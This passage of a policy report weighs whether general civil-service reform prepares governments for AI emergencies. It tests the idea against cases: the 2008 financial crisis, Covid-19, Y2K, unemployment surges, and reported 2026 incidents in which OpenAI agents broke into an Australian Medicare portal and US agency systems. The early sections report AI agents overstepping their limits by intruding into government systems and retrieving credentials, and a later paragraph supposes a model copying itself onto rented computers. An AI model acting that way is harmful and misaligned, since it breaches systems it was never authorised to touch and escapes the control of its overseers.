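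General reform would have done least about the government's dependence on OpenAI. In its email of 10 September, the company wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a later public statement, which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. To find such errors for itself, a government needs a legal right to the company's records and people who can reconstruct what an AI agent did. It may also need a lot of computing power. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. At that rate, the donor's whole $10 million would last less than three weeks.

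Progress since then has also depended on OpenAI. The company began monitoring its models in real time during tests and reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. No Australian law required this. On 10 November the government announced plans for a safety regulator, penalties for companies that fail to report incidents quickly, and independent assessments of AI models by the AI Safety Institute. It expects to put the new standards before parliament in 2027. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not released the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so outsiders cannot check the deputy prime minister's claim that the review found Australia's cyber agencies among the best in the world.

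The breach did little damage. The agent read internal files and aggregate statistics, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Officials might have moved faster if hospitals had lost power. But nobody at Services Australia could know on 10 September that the incident was minor, because nobody had read the email.

### Unemployment claims rise tenfold

Suppose several large employers replace much of their office staff with AI in the same few months, and new unemployment claims rise to ten times their usual level. This would be an AI emergency, because people who have lost their pay need money within weeks.

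| What the government must do | Mark |
|---|---|
| Receive and check ten times as many claims | General capacity |
| Pay eligible people within weeks | General capacity |
| Stop false claims | General capacity |
| Extend benefits for people who cannot find work | Legal authority |
| Judge whether the lost jobs will come back | AI expertise |

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance. Jennifer Pahlka says in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era* that New Jersey's scheme has 7,119 pages of active regulations. She thinks nobody can administer such a scheme properly, and that its brittleness is especially dangerous because claims may suddenly rise tenfold or twentyfold in a crisis. The page count is only a rough sign of these problems. Some pages may protect claimants, and staff may rarely need others. The number of rules that require a person to act on each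 claim would be a better measure.

When claims surge tenfold, simpler rules and better software help much more than faster hiring. Imagine a state that normally receives 10,000 claims a week, processes them all by hand, and can handle 15,000 with overtime. If claims rise to 100,000 a week, the backlog grows by 85,000 a week and passes half a million after six weeks. With twice the staff, it would still grow by 70,000 a week. But if the state could settle 85 percent of claims automatically, the original staff could handle the other 15,000 by working overtime.

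Simplification can also make fraud easier. Checking how a claimant's last job ended is slow, and Pahlka, on ChinaTalk, doubts that all this effort serves the purpose of the scheme. She may be right, but a state that drops checks without adding better ones will pay more false claims. In 2020 and 2021, honest claimants in American states waited weeks or months for money while criminals collected benefits in other people's names. A reform has to improve both speed and accuracy, for instance by automatically matching claims against employers' wage records. An applicant should show the donor what auditors found in its state for those two years, both the share of first payments that arrived on time and the sum lost to fraud. The donor needs these figures to tell which problem the project would fix.

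Pahlka expects AI to make simplifying thousands of pages much easier, but points out that it cannot get the new law passed. Every bad rule, she says, benefits some group. So the donor would mostly be paying for political work in state legislatures, where the result is uncertain. The surge might also last longer than the scheme can handle. Unemployment insurance pays for a limited number of weeks, which suits a recession better than an economy in which whole occupations have disappeared. Extending the payments would take new legal authority and a great deal of money.

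The case for general capacity is strongest in this scenario, but that doesn't make the project AI preparation. Recessions and pandemics also cause surges in claims, and a reformed scheme would cope better with those too. The project counts as AI preparation only if AI readiness supplies more than half of its expected value. If the donor expects two ordinary surges for every one that AI causes, and all three do similar harm, AI accounts for only a third of the surge benefit. Counting the value of better service in normal years would lower AI's share further, so the project would fail that test.

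Better security for the Medicare portal raises the same difficulty. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that human hackers had been stealing Australians' data for years, including the details of 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus in 2022. A donor could still argue that AI agents will make attacks so much more frequent that most of the benefit comes from stopping AI attacks, but would need to estimate the increase.

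### CISA and the American incidents of 2026

The United States had similar intrusions. OpenAI's agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might break into government systems. OpenAI disclosed the incidents the following month.

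The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting civilian federal networks, had lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's disclosure is not enough to blame the intrusions on those losses, because it leaves unclear whether CISA noticed the agents, what it did about them, and what the departed staff would have done differently. Australian agencies missed a similar intrusion without having gone through CISA's cuts, which is another reason to be cautious about blaming them.

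The broader effect of the losses on the agency is clearer. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* found former staff, politicians of both parties and people in industry who thought CISA had become much weaker, even at core tasks such as protecting federal networks. It had closed whole divisions, and some organisations that used to ask it for help had begun to look elsewhere. Many of these sources spoke anonymously, and some had lost their jobs at CISA, but the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee also said that many of the best people had left.

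The most plausible link between CISA's job cuts and the AI incidents is the loss of red-team members, who attack government systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that they were among those who lost their jobs. A red team might have found the kind of weakness that an agent exploits to get into a government website, but it is unclear whether one would have tested the particular websites involved. CISA also gained work during this period, including a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny.

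In August 2026, five Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate the cuts at CISA. Their letter said that little was known about how the cuts had affected the agency's services, as ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports.

Staff shortages had a more direct effect in March 2026, this time because a partial government shutdown had put 60 percent of CISA's workforce on leave. The acting director, Nick Andersen, said that the agency could do little beyond responding to imminent threats. That month, hackers linked to Iran wiped 200,000 devices at the medical company Stryker and broke into the FBI director's personal email, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. Even at full strength, CISA might not have prevented either attack, and neither is evidence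 about rogue AI agents. But Andersen's account shows that an agency short of people gives up prevention first, and old portals like the Australian one need preventive work.

Rebuilding has been slow. In June the homeland security secretary said that CISA probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. In September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearances. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that by late November the agency had waived its hiring limits and added more than 200 people, with over 400 more to come. Faster clearances would have helped, and a donor could support them as a general reform.

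But better hiring rules would not have prevented the losses. President Trump had been hostile to CISA since it contradicted his false claims about the 2020 election. His administration's proposed 2027 budget would have cut about 900 of the agency's jobs while the homeland security secretary was asking for more. Before funding hiring reform at such an agency, a donor should find out whether its political leaders want to keep the people it hires.

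CISA may eventually provide better evidence. Its October strategy sets out a year of reviewing its capabilities and reporting on progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the agency publishes how quickly it detects intrusions and warns the organisations affected, a donor could see whether those times fall as the new staff arrive.

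## Test the argument against the 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis is the strongest precedent for having an independent expert agency handle a fast-moving emergency. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could commit tens of billions of dollars in a day, while Congress took two weeks to pass a rescue. But the Federal Reserve had failed to foresee the crisis. It is also a specialist body with unusual powers, so its success doesn't automatically support reforming the ordinary civil service.

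### From Bear Stearns to the stress tests

By 2007, banks in many countries held large amounts of debt backed by American mortgages. They had paid for much of it with loans they had to renew every few days, or even every night. When house prices fell, their lenders stopped renewing these loans.

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, had about $18 billion in cash and easily sold assets on Monday 10 March 2008, and about $2 billion by Thursday evening. On Friday the Fed lent it $12.9 billion. On Sunday JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it, with the Fed financing about $29 billion of its mortgage assets.

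The Fed normally lends only to commercial banks, so it relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Congress wrote this clause in 1932 to let the Fed lend to other borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and widened it in 1991 so that securities firms could borrow more easily. The Fed had not made a loan under it since the 1930s.

In September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, ran out of lenders. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer, but British regulators would not let Barclays guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with $639 billion in assets, and panic spread.

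Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, later said that the Fed could not legally save Lehman because the bank lacked adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He argues that Lehman probably had enough collateral, that officials never did the analysis needed to settle the question, and that the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, effectively made a decision that legally belonged to the Fed. If Ball is right, the Fed had the capacity to act and chose badly, which is Caplan's complaint about research on state capacity.

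The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage debt. The government took a stake of almost 80 percent in return. Its total commitment to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion, and it got the money back with a profit.

Foreign banks also needed dollars, which their central banks could not create. The Fed supplied those dollars through swap lines. In a swap, the Fed gives another central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if they don't repay. The Fed had opened lines worth $24 billion with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007. After Lehman failed, it extended them to 14 central banks and removed the limits for the four largest.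 The amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion.

Paulson, meanwhile, needed money from Congress, and on 20 September he sent it a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. One clause would have stopped courts from reviewing his decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 7 percent that day. The House passed a revised bill on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion directly into banks instead of starting with the mortgage assets. The law was broad enough to allow the change, though some members of Congress felt misled.

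Early in 2009, nobody knew which banks were still sound. Regulators sent more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists to estimate what the 19 largest would lose over two years if the recession got worse than expected. They published each bank's results on 7 May. Ten banks needed a combined $75 billion more, and most of them raised it from private investors.

Investors believed these "stress tests" partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own. European regulators published tests of 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and Ireland needed an international rescue four months later. Public government tests of AI models could also reassure people and still be wrong.

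### Why the Fed could act so quickly

The Fed had its own balance sheet, could create the money it lent, and had legal authority under Section 13(3). Its assets grew from about $900 billion before Lehman failed to more than $2 trillion by the end of the year, without needing a vote in Congress. The Fed could therefore act faster than the Treasury. It committed $85 billion to AIG four days after the company urgently warned about its cash, while Paulson waited 13 days for a law.

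The Fed's staff also knew the work. Traders at the New York Fed dealt with the big banks every day, and several of the emergency programmes adapted things they already did, such as auctions and loans against collateral. The Fed had run swap lines since 1962, and it already had contacts at the European Central Bank because central bankers from the main economies had been meeting regularly for decades.

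Access to private data mattered just as much. Examiners had a legal right to see commercial banks' internal records, and without it the stress tests would have been guesswork. The Fed had no such right at AIG, and it learned how much trouble the company was in only shortly before it had to decide whether to make the loan.

People often credit all this to the Fed's independence, and its independence from Congress's annual budget was essential. Its independence from the president mattered little, because Bush supported the rescues and had no reason to dismiss anyone. The crisis therefore provides little evidence of how the Fed would have behaved if the president had wanted it to do nothing.

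General capacity mattered more once the government had to deal with millions of people instead of a few dozen firms. In early 2009 the Treasury launched a programme to reduce mortgage payments for three to four million homeowners. It relied on the private companies that collected the payments, which lost documents, struggled with complicated rules and often had little reason to help. By the end of 2010 only about half a million homeowners had a permanent reduction in force. By contrast, the government had put $125 billion into nine large banks in about two weeks. The mortgage programme is the best evidence from the 2008 crisis for the readiness claim, and it resembles the imagined surge in unemployment claims more than it does an escaped AI model.

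### The supervisors who missed it

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, appointed by Congress, concluded in its January 2011 report that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had often had the power to prevent it. Its main example was the Fed, which had been able since 1994 to restrict reckless mortgage lending but issued strong rules only in July 2008. The commission also said that officials added to the panic by acting inconsistently when they saved Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and then saved AIG.

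Only the six members chosen by Democrats endorsed the report. Three of the four Republican appointees pointed out that countries with quite different regulators also had housing bubbles, and the fourth blamed American housing policy. Their objections make it less certain that better supervision would have prevented the crisis, but supervisors still failed to foresee it. Bernanke and his staff were among the best-informed economists in the world, yet they were much better at responding to the emergency than at recognising it. In March 2007, Bernanke told Congress that trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

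The Office of Thrift Supervision did worse. It regulated savings banks and was also the federal agency responsible for overseeing AIG as a group. It had three of the strengths people admire in the Fed: specialist staff, access to confidential data and a budget that did not depend on Congress. But the firms it supervised funded it through fees, and some could choose their regulator. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to the agency in March 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue, became the largest bank failure in American history. In May 2008 an agency official let IndyMac, a Californian lender, backdate $18 million of new capital so that the bank looked healthier than it was. IndyMac failed two months later. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

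Anyone designing an AI agency should take this failure at least as seriously as the Fed's success. There are far fewer leading AI companies than there were savings banks, so an agency funded by their fees would depend heavily on each one.

Britain had an independent, expert central bank too, and still let a bank run start. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) shared responsibility for financial stability, and none of them was clearly in charge. They knew by mid-August 2007 that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, was in trouble. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency help, and by the next morning customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full. The queues ended after the chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed all deposits on 17 September, and the government nationalised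 the bank in February 2008.

The problem was partly that Britain had no special legal procedure for taking over a failing bank, and partly ordinary management failures at the FSA. The FSA's own auditors found that it had assigned too few staff to Northern Rock, that those staff had engaged too little with the bank, and that managers had not checked their work properly. Better routine administration might have helped with these management failures.

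### The price in legitimacy

The Fed could act quickly because unelected officials could risk vast sums without a vote. Many Americans concluded that the government had saved bankers while families lost their homes, and Congress responded by restricting the Fed's emergency lending in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed now needs the treasury secretary's approval to lend under section 13(3), must lend through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and may not lend to insolvent firms, so it could not repeat the loans to Bear Stearns or AIG. It has still used the narrower power, notably during Covid-19, but an agency that uses a broad emergency power can expect to have less power in the next crisis.

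In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that such power is legitimate only under certain conditions. In his view, legislators should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if they can give it a clear goal that people can monitor, the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled, and elected politicians would otherwise be tempted to break their own promises. The agency should not make big choices about who gains and who loses, and legislators should decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes it to the edge of its powers.

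Control of inflation passes this test fairly easily, but AI safety does not, at least not yet. People disagree about how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, and no measure of AI risk is as simple as an inflation rate. Stopping one company's model also immediately creates winners and losers. A narrower task, such as measuring whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, comes much closer to passing. Tucker's principles therefore support an independent tester more readily than an independent regulator with wide discretion.

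### Independence in American law after June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to create an independent AI regulator in the United States. It ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a reason. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without giving a reason too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that the Court later declined to review the dismissal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board.

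The ruling rests on an argument about legitimacy. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power can be accountable to the public only if the president can remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and thought it would free presidents to defy the laws they are supposed to carry out, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Roberts has a point about emergencies, since voters can punish a president for a bad response but cannot punish a commissioner. Sotomayor's worry matters more in the years before an emergency, when a regulator may have to restrain a company the president likes.

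The Fed is the only exception so far. In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage applications, which she denies. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, five of the nine Supreme Court justices let her stay while her lawsuit continues. They held that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor and must first give her or him notice and a chance to respond.

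The majority based the exception on history. The first Congress created a national bank in 1791 that was largely free of presidential control, and the justices saw the Fed as its descendant. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need a similar precedent from the founding era to get the same protection, but it is hard to think of one for AI.

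Even the Fed's protection is under strain. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegation would justify removing Cook, and Roberts noted that Trump could try again with proper notice. In August the White House gave her until the 26th to respond, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). In October Trump set up a three-member committee to consider whether there were grounds to remove her, according to Anews' *Trump renews push to oust Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Its members include his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. In November Cook's lawyers refused to take part, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee had set its hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's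 *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).

A president can also apply pressure without dismissing anyone. Trump and the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, have spoken several times since May, and the calls Trump has revealed do not appear in Warsh's published calendars, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him to praise strong US economy* (2026). But the Fed raised interest rates in September even though Trump wanted them lower.

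Putting AI regulation inside the Fed would not avoid the problem. Jones Day (2026) quotes the *Cook* opinion as saying that Congress may not give the Fed new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The dissenters asked whether even the Fed's existing powers over banks, which the stress tests relied on, are close enough to monetary policy. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the majority left that question open.

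Whether a president can control an AI agency will depend largely on what the agency does. The Court counted issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power, so an agency that could order a company to suspend a model would almost certainly answer to the president. A body that only tests models and publishes the results might not exercise executive power, though the Court did not define the term's limits.

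Congress has other ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act, but warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They would be a poor choice for an agency meant to respond within hours.

*Slaughter* also matters to the donor with a civil-service project. It leaves some doubt about the job protections of ordinary officials, which rest largely on nineteenth-century decisions. A reform that relies on those protections to keep good staff therefore carries a new legal risk.

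### What an AI agency could copy

| What the Fed had in 2008 | Counterpart in an AI emergency | Could an AI agency have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money that it could create | Money for staff, contractors and computing power | Partly: a legislature can provide a standing fund, but a limited one |
| A broad emergency power already in law | Power to make a company suspend a model or switch off computers | Yes, if legislators pass it beforehand |
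| Staff who dealt with the markets daily | Staff who test advanced models constantly | Yes, but it must compete with company salaries |
| Confidential data from banks | Unreleased models, and records of what they did | Yes, through law or agreements with companies |
| Foreign partners with similar powers and aims | AI bodies in other countries | Partly: most can test and advise but cannot give orders |
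| Leaders whom the president could not freely dismiss | The same protection | Almost certainly not in the United States, if it can give orders to companies |
| A tool that could calm most panics | None known | No |

Most of what an AI agency could copy requires legislation or money for a specialist body. Civil-service reform would help mainly with recruiting staff. The response to the banking panic therefore counts against the premise that general preparation is better than specific preparation. The mortgage programme and the FSA's failures support general reform, but for large-scale administration and routine supervision rather than for the first days of a panic.

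The biggest difference is that governments lack an equivalent tool for AI. A bank run happens because each customer fears that others will get their money out first, so a believable promise can stop it before anyone has to pay, as Darling's guarantee did. No promise will stop an AI model that has copied itself onto rented computers. The closest equivalent is an order to switch the machines off. A mistaken order could immediately harm hospitals or businesses that rely on the model, whereas a central bank usually has some chance of getting a mistaken loan back.

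The Fed also drew on long experience. The *Cook* opinion lists major panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907, all before Congress created the Fed in 1913, and the agency still failed to contain the banking collapse of the 1930s. AI bodies have only a few small incidents to learn from. If an AI emergency took the form of a banking panic, for example after an attack on payment systems, the Fed could respond with its existing tools.

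Failing banks also had a strong reason to tell the Fed about their problems, because they needed its money. An AI company that has lost control of a model needs nothing comparable from the government and may fear lawsuits or a ban. AIG's executives called the New York Fed while the company still had cash, whereas OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already found.

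## Test the argument against Covid-19, the year 2000 bug and industrialisation

Covid-19, the year 2000 computer bug and the arrival of Western industrial powers in East Asia are fairer tests of general capacity than the 2008 crisis because they involved far more of each government. In 2008 the Federal Reserve dealt mostly with a few dozen firms. These broader cases only weakly support the readiness claim. Countries with effective governments may have lost fewer people to Covid-19, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of good government from that of wealth. The quickest successes came from special programmes that bypassed the ordinary civil service.

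### How to read a historical case

In a crisis, as in the studies of growth, wealth and public trust can explain what looks like the effect of good government. The most useful comparisons hold both roughly constant, such as those between countries with similar incomes or between two programmes of the same government.

People also remember the emergency programmes that worked. Reformers often cite Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, but seldom mention the swine flu programme of 1976. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, which was impressive administration, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccinations stopped after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. A donor who studies only the successes will miss cases like this, where a government did the wrong thing quickly.

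Prevention is the hardest to judge because nothing happens when it succeeds. If a government repairs its computers and they keep working, the repairs may have prevented failures, or the computers may never have been at risk. The best evidence comes from places that skipped the repairs, or from records of the faults engineers found when they tested the systems.

### Which countries lost fewer people to Covid-19

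In October 2019, shortly before the pandemic, experts published the Global Health Security Index, which scored almost every country on its readiness for one. The United States ranked first and Britain second. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) checked scores like these against what happened in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021.

They looked separately at the share of people who caught the virus and the share of infected people who died. They then adjusted both figures for differences between countries that governments cannot quickly change. For infections these included season, altitude and income, and for deaths they included age, which alone explained 47 percent of the variation. Next, they compared the adjusted figures with 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, 7 of health care and 10 of politics and society. They tested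 each measure separately and set a strict threshold for significance, because testing so many would otherwise produce some false positives.

None of the preparedness scores predicted infections or the share of infected people who died. Nor did the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which is closer to what civil-service reformers want to improve. Countries whose people trusted the government or each other had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption, but none of these factors was linked to the share of infected people who died. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 13 percent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented 40 percent.

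Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to show causes. Some of the surveys of trust date from 2020 or 2021, so a good response to the virus may have raised trust, rather than trust improving the response. The adjustment for income could also hide a benefit of good government. If capable officials make a country richer and that wealth protects people, the method counts the protection as an effect of wealth. The study did not explain about 60 percent of the variation in infections.

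Other researchers have found that preparation did help. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) counted excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) because many governments failed to record most of their Covid-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. A country with 30,000 excess deaths scores 1.5 if American rates would have produced 20,000.

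After this correction for age, better-prepared countries had fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.39). Without it, they seemed to have slightly more (+0.11), largely because they have more old people. The correlation with deaths was stronger for government effectiveness (−0.60) but not for public confidence in government (−0.37).

That −0.60 is a simple correlation that does not account for income, so it does not prove that effective government saves lives, though an applicant could quote it as proof. A donor should check for this weakness first. Ledesma and colleagues did control for income when they tested the overall preparedness index, and they still found a link with excess deaths. The link disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist instead. In countries with poor records, all such figures come partly from statistical models, so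 a finding that depends on the choice of model is fragile. Isaac also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

Bollyky's team had already adjusted for age and uncounted deaths, so those corrections cannot explain why the studies disagree. The studies measured different outcomes and differed in what else they controlled for. The corrections do explain why the earliest studies made preparation look harmful. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that rich countries recorded about 75 percent of their Covid-19 deaths, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded 9 percent, so good surveillance made a country look worse. After adjustment for missing deaths and age, a 10 percent higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 16 percent lower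 100 days after a country's first case and about 10 percent lower after 300 days, though the later estimate was barely statistically significant.

The comparison can also give opposite results depending on its date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger European Union countries and Britain, better-prepared countries had more deaths per head early in the pandemic (+0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

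The latest study is the most useful for a donor because it separates countries by wealth. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used death records from 59 countries. Across all of them, higher preparedness scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker within advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. Much of the overall pattern arose because advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer deaths.

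Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, so the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit. Early detection was also linked to fewer deaths in 2021, even after controlling for the type of economy. Still, a donor considering a grant in a rich country wants to know whether better-run rich countries do better than worse-run ones, and there is little evidence that they do.

Preparedness strongly predicted lower mortality in non-island countries but did not predict it in island ones, according to a briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand. Islands could close their borders. New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year, according to independent estimates in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*.

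The finding about trust may be the most reliable of these, but it gives little support to the donor's project. Faster hiring will not make citizens trust one another, and trust between citizens had the larger effect. Trust in government might rise slowly if services improve. It would matter most in an AI emergency that required millions of people to do something, such as stop using a compromised payment app, and much less if the task were to find one AI model on rented computers.

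### The failed American test and the vaccine programmes

Comparing programmes within one government avoids many of these problems, because wealth and trust are the same for each programme. In 2020, for example, the United States government produced one of the pandemic's worst early failures and one of its greatest successes.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a test for the virus in mid-January and sent out kits in early February, but many state laboratories could not get them to work. According to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the CDC had a working test within two months of China's publication of the virus's genome. South Korea had approved a commercial test by 4 February. Until 29 February, federal rules also made it hard for American hospitals and universities to use their own tests, so the faulty CDC kit delayed testing across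 almost the whole country.

The inspector general found weaknesses in how the agency managed its laboratories. The recommendations were to write procedures for developing tests, plan how to find staff and space in an emergency, and control documents properly. Dark Daily reports that the laboratories involved used two incompatible document systems, and that staff could not always tell a current procedure from a draft or an obsolete one. Contamination may have ruined the kits, but the agency's scientists never determined the cause. BuzzFeed News blames decades of neglect and a decision to assemble two critical parts in the same building, and suspects a different laboratory from the one official investigators criticised.

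Whichever laboratory was at fault, the CDC was a specialist body with an outstanding reputation, and it seems to have failed at ordinary management. This is some of the best evidence from the pandemic that general capacity matters, though it supports a narrow kind of reform. A donor might have prevented the failure by paying for a quality audit of those laboratories, but probably not by changing how the government promotes its staff.

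Operation Warp Speed began on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, 210 days later. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, ran it with an army general, Gustave Perna. They had more than $10 billion to spend, and contracting powers that let them avoid much of the usual procurement procedure. They backed six vaccines and paid for factories before anyone knew which would work. The programme could still succeed if one or two vaccines failed, whereas the country had relied on a single test. It also drew on years of publicly funded research on coronaviruses, which is why Moderna could design its vaccine within days of seeing the genome.

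Britain's Vaccine Taskforce worked in much the same way. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister and hired people from industry. The taskforce ordered seven different vaccines, and Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December. Bingham later complained that the civil service had too few people with scientific or commercial experience. Her complaint could support the case for better recruitment, but the taskforce also shows that a government short of such people can borrow them if its leaders care enough and the people are willing to come.

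Ordinary administration became important again once vaccines existed. By 30 December, the American government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but health workers had given only about 2.8 million. States had to organise the injections, often through overstretched local health departments. Britain's National Health Service could invite people by age from its existing patient lists, and it had given 15 million first doses by mid-February. Overwhelmed unemployment offices had the same problem as the American vaccinators. Special programmes can buy or invent something quickly, but they struggle to reach every household without a working system already in place.

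### A plan for the wrong virus

Britain's second place in the preparedness rankings rested partly on years of planning for influenza. Its main pandemic strategy, from 2011, was designed more to cope with the spread of a virus than to stop it. The government had spent more than £400 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which does not work against coronaviruses. In July 2024 the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

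This partly favours general preparation over specific preparation. Britain's plan would have been more useful if officials had asked what any fast-spreading virus would require, including mass testing and a way to isolate people. But South Korea did well in early 2020 thanks to even more specific preparation. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Unlike Britain, it had the right threat in mind. A plan for any fast-spreading virus would also have been far narrower than civil-service reform, as would a laboratory for testing any new AI model.

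Britain has since changed its methods, but its National Security Risk Assessment still excludes emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In 2026 the government assessed 23 of its response capabilities directly and, for the first time, had a team look for flaws in the assessment. A donor could ask which of those 23 capabilities a proposed reform would improve.

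### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Systems that calculated ages, interest or expiry dates could then fail at about the same time. Some failed early, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

Companies and governments spent several years finding, correcting and testing the affected code. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put the American share at around $100 billion, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems. The Social Security Administration had started in 1989 and had more than 30 million lines of code to check. Most other agencies began much later. Only about a third of the federal government's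 most important systems were ready in early 1998, but almost all were by December 1999.

Agencies prepared for the year 2000 bug without any general reform of the civil service. President Clinton appointed a former budget official, John Koskinen, to coordinate the work. The budget office published progress figures every quarter, and a Republican congressman, Stephen Horn, gave each agency a letter grade. Contractors wrote much of the code. To encourage companies to share information about faults, Congress passed a law in 1998 that limited their liability for what they disclosed about their readiness. AI companies that fear lawsuits might report accidents sooner under a similar law.

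When 2000 arrived, little went wrong. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites failed for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

Sceptics asked why Italy, which started late, and Russia, which spent very little, also came through almost unharmed. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was wasteful, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Small firms and schools in rich countries had mostly done that, and they were fine too.

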